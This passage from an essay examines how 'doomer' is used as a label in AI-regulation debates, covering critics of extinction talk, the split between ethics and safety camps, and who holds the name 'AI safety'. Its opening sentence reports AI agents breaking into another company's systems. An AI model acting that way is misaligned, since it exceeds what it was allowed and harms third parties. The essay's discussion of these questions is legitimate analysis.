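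In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, an event that fits both sides' lists of dangers. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, counts such break-ins among the dangers rules should address now, along with cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud. He thinks dealing with these is also the best way to prepare for anything worse, and he wants lawmakers to design "pull-the-plug options" in case they are needed. Barrett is less dismissive than Bender, who said in May that superintelligence was never going to happen.

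### How extinction talk could help AI companies

These critics also think that predictions of extinction benefit the companies that make AI. Bender told KQED that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype", because anyone who says a product could kill us all is also saying that it is very powerful. In her view, doomers and AI enthusiasts agree that the technology is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome. Hanna added that many doomers are also enthusiasts. Her example was Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario with one ending in which everyone dies. She said he worked at OpenAI. He had in fact left the company, but Dario Amodei and Elon Musk would have been good examples.

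Nathalie Maréchal, a technology-policy researcher, argued that talk of a superintelligence with its own aims lets the people who build and sell AI avoid responsibility. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons, she said on Bender and Hanna's podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), forget that nobody thinks the bombs make the decisions. Barrett similarly complained that Sam Altman and Amodei describe the danger as though someone else had to prevent it. If Amodei thinks the industry should slow down, Barrett wrote, he should slow down his own company.

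The American Prospect's writers were even more suspicious. Amodei had suggested that the largest AI companies be allowed to coordinate a slowdown, which antitrust law might otherwise forbid. Cooper called this a request for help in setting up a cartel. Wimbish and Dayen suspected that the companies wanted to slow down because they were spending money too fast. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, thinks it is already harmful for politicians to accept that AI is about to transform the world, because they then debate policy on the industry's terms.

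These accounts of the companies' motives don't fit together very well. A company that wants to excite investors has good reason to exaggerate what its products can do, but much less reason to ask permission to stop improving them. And if warnings of extinction reliably helped the industry, it would be odd for industry-backed super PACs to attack the people who give them. The warnings may still help some companies at some times, which would be a reason to examine those companies' motives but has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

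Some who made this kind of argument did not dismiss extinction outright. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) quoted the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries", meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with present ones, but it also advised against rejecting the nightmare scenarios out of hand.

### "Doomer" as a name for someone else

In the KQED interview, Bender defined doomers as people who have a high p(doom) or who "take that question seriously in the first place". Both parts fit the original sense of the word.

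What these critics wrote about Bernie Sanders, who shares many of their aims, is the best evidence of how they use "doomer". Muldowney praised his concern for workers but wished he would stop "taking cues from AI Doomers like Hinton". In April 2026 Sanders hosted a panel on the existential threat of AI with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Hanna called it disappointing to see him go "deeper and deeper into the doomer space", and noted that he mentioned jobs and data centers only in passing. Maréchal had been impressed by an event Sanders held with labor leaders a few weeks earlier, apart from a few "doomer shibboleths" in his opening remarks.

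None of them called Sanders a doomer for wanting to protect jobs or limit data centers, but The Dossier used "doomerism" for exactly those positions. Sanders therefore drew the same insult in two senses, and the people who favored regulation used the original one.

Gebru seems to have made the same distinction. Blockchain.News' *Timnit Gebru Critiques TESCREAL Narratives* (2026) reports that in May she criticized Sanders for adopting "doomer" views that help AI companies market their products. The article is a weak source because it reads like an automated summary. But in one of her own posts, Gebru called privacy, the subject of a video Sanders had made about AI, "a real problem".

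Some of these critics also call people "doomers" because of their associations. Maréchal referred to "the effective altruists slash doomers" and complained that their money was pouring into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. This is very close to Sacks's "Doomer Industrial Complex", though the two speakers' politics differ.

Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* discusses two politicians who backed the same bill. It calls Sanders "a full-blown AI doomer", since he talked at length about existential risk when he announced the bill. It does not apply the label to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who also used the word "existential", but about problems such as deepfakes and electricity costs. If the writer had been using "doomer" for supporters of the bill, it would have applied to both.

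### Do their opponents call them doomers?

People who favor AI rules but reject extinction forecasts mostly don't seem to be called doomers. Searches for Gebru, for "AI ethicists" in general, for Karen Hao and for Ed Zitron, a writer who thinks AI is a financial bubble, turned up no opponent of regulation who called them doomers. Four searches would miss much of what people say on podcasts and social media, so there are probably some examples. At least one writer grouped Gebru with Eliezer Yudkowsky, in the 2023 blog post.

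Hostile writers had other names for them:

- Pirate Wires' *Robots Are Racist* (2023), from an outlet that complains of an "anti-tech press", described an army of AI's critics. It put Yudkowsky at the head of the most virulent part and discussed "AI ethicists" separately. The title makes fun of their concern about bias, much as other critics called Colorado's law "woke".
- *"The AI Con" Con*, a scathing review of Bender and Hanna's book, calls them "AI naysayers". Its main charge is that they describe AI as it was in 2020.

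Nirit Weiss-Blatt also listed Gebru and Bender separately from the doomers in her 2026 review. Perhaps their opponents avoid calling them doomers because it would be confusing. Bender is best known for her view that AI is much less capable than its makers claim, which would be an unusual view for a doomer.

Industry figures who did use the insult had clearer targets. Clarke's *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic* quotes Marc Andreessen, the investor whose firm backs Leading the Future, on a free month-long residency for people who make videos about AI's dangers. Andreessen called "the inner party of AI doomerism" a "Berkeley lifestyle grift" backed by dark money, and said its outer party was young people who believed the propaganda. His usage combines the word's original sense with use by association. He didn't need to stretch the word to apply it to the residency, whose web address was a plea not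 to kill us.

The ethics critics have a different grievance about press coverage. Techdirt's *If You’re Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* complains that articles about people who dislike AI fixate on the "doomer narrative", when much of the hostility is justified anger at the people getting rich from AI. Someone who read only such articles might well conclude that every critic of AI was a doomer, which could produce the blurring Gary Marcus complained of even if nobody meant to insult him.

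### More than two camps

The quarrel between these researchers and people who fear extinction became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. Some of the strongest criticism came from other people trying to reduce AI's harm to society, who thought the letter ignored what AI companies were already doing.

Bristow and colleagues think sorting people into an ethics camp and a safety camp is itself harmful. When everyone is assigned to one of two exclusive groups, it is easier to stereotype the other side and overlook people with mixed views. They compare this to the politics of climate change and Covid. Sorting people this way also reduces the number of "surprising validators", people whose support for an idea carries weight because their own side would expect them to reject it. Gebru would be one if she endorsed a safety plan for frontier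 models.

Dividing people into two camps also leaves out many disagreements, such as whether AI will soon do most useful work, whether freely available models are dangerous, and whether AI companies benefit from talk of extinction. People can combine their answers in many ways. Benjamin Riley, quoted by Willison (2024), objected similarly when a journalist divided critics into those who think AI is fake and those who think it is dangerous. Riley proposed at least nine groups.

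Some of the people involved would reply that the division is real and worth keeping. Maréchal thinks progressives who ally with effective altruists mistakenly assume that an enemy's enemy is a friend. Transformer reported that Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused traditional AI-safety groups of "coziness around AI development".

Later research supports part of Bristow and colleagues' argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to analyze interviews from the *Lex Fridman Podcast*. The models broke each argument into facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values, and compared optimistic conclusions with other speakers' pessimistic ones. Two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers.

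| Topic | Optimist–pessimist pairs that contradicted each other | What they mainly disagreed about |
|---|---|---|
| **Existential risk** | 82% | Forecasts and causes |
| **Jobs** | 37% | Forecasts and causes |
| **Human relationships** | 26% | Definitions and values had a much larger role |

In most of the supposed disagreements about jobs and relationships, both sides could have been right. The disagreements about existential risk were usually real, but rarely about values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both considered extinction unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do at the time, but they disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from its mistakes.

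This fits Bristow and colleagues' suggestion that the two camps' root disagreement is about the likelihood of uncontrollable AI. The evidence is indirect, though, because the study compared optimists with pessimists on one podcast, whereas Bender and Yudkowsky are both pessimists of a sort. Comparing those two might well reveal more disagreement about values. Koçak and colleagues use "doomers" for people concerned about existential risk, and describe advocates of "responsible development" as a separate group who consider that concern a distraction.

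### Who took the name "AI safety"?

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, an essay in Palladium Magazine, Landau-Taylor (2025) gives a different account of how the groups came to be confused with each other. He says that people who feared extinction first called their cause "AI safety", and that groups with smaller concerns, such as bias and misinformation, then took over the name because they wanted the authority it had gained from endorsements by famous scientists such as Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton. The doomers switched to "AI alignment" but lost that name too. Yudkowsky then suggested "AI Notkilleveryoneism", which was hard for other groups to take over but never caught on. That left "AI doomers" as the only name most people understood.

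If this is right, the meaning of "doomer" could have widened without any effort by opponents of regulation. For example, a group that campaigns against biased mortgage software might start calling its work AI safety. A reporter who has learned that "doomer" is slang for AI-safety people might then call the group's members doomers, without ill will and without knowing that the group has never mentioned extinction.

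The story has two problems. Landau-Taylor doesn't name any of the groups that supposedly took the name "AI safety" to borrow its authority, and the best-known critics of extinction forecasts seem not to want the name and even make fun of it. Cooper uses "AI safety advocates" for people from the rationalist and effective altruist movements. According to net.wars' review, *The AI Con* describes "AI safety" as something doomers promote with "fake scenarios". Merve Hickok, who works on fairness, also treated it as the name of a rival cause.

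The doomers also kept the name "AI safety." Landau-Taylor's own list of doomer organizations includes the Center for AI Safety and the Safe AI Forum.

A better argument is that "safety" was always going to be hard to reserve for one danger. Bristow and colleagues note that using it only for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people it affects. That argument relies on the ordinary meaning of the word and doesn't depend on envy of Hinton's reputation. Utah's HB 286 shows how easily one bill can cover different kinds of safety.

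The mechanism Landau-Taylor describes may still have applied to groups closer to the original cause. His list of doomer organizations also includes Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. That group works on the most advanced models, so Punchbowl's reporters could have gone from "AI safety" to calling Carson's side "doomers" even if researchers who study bias played no part.
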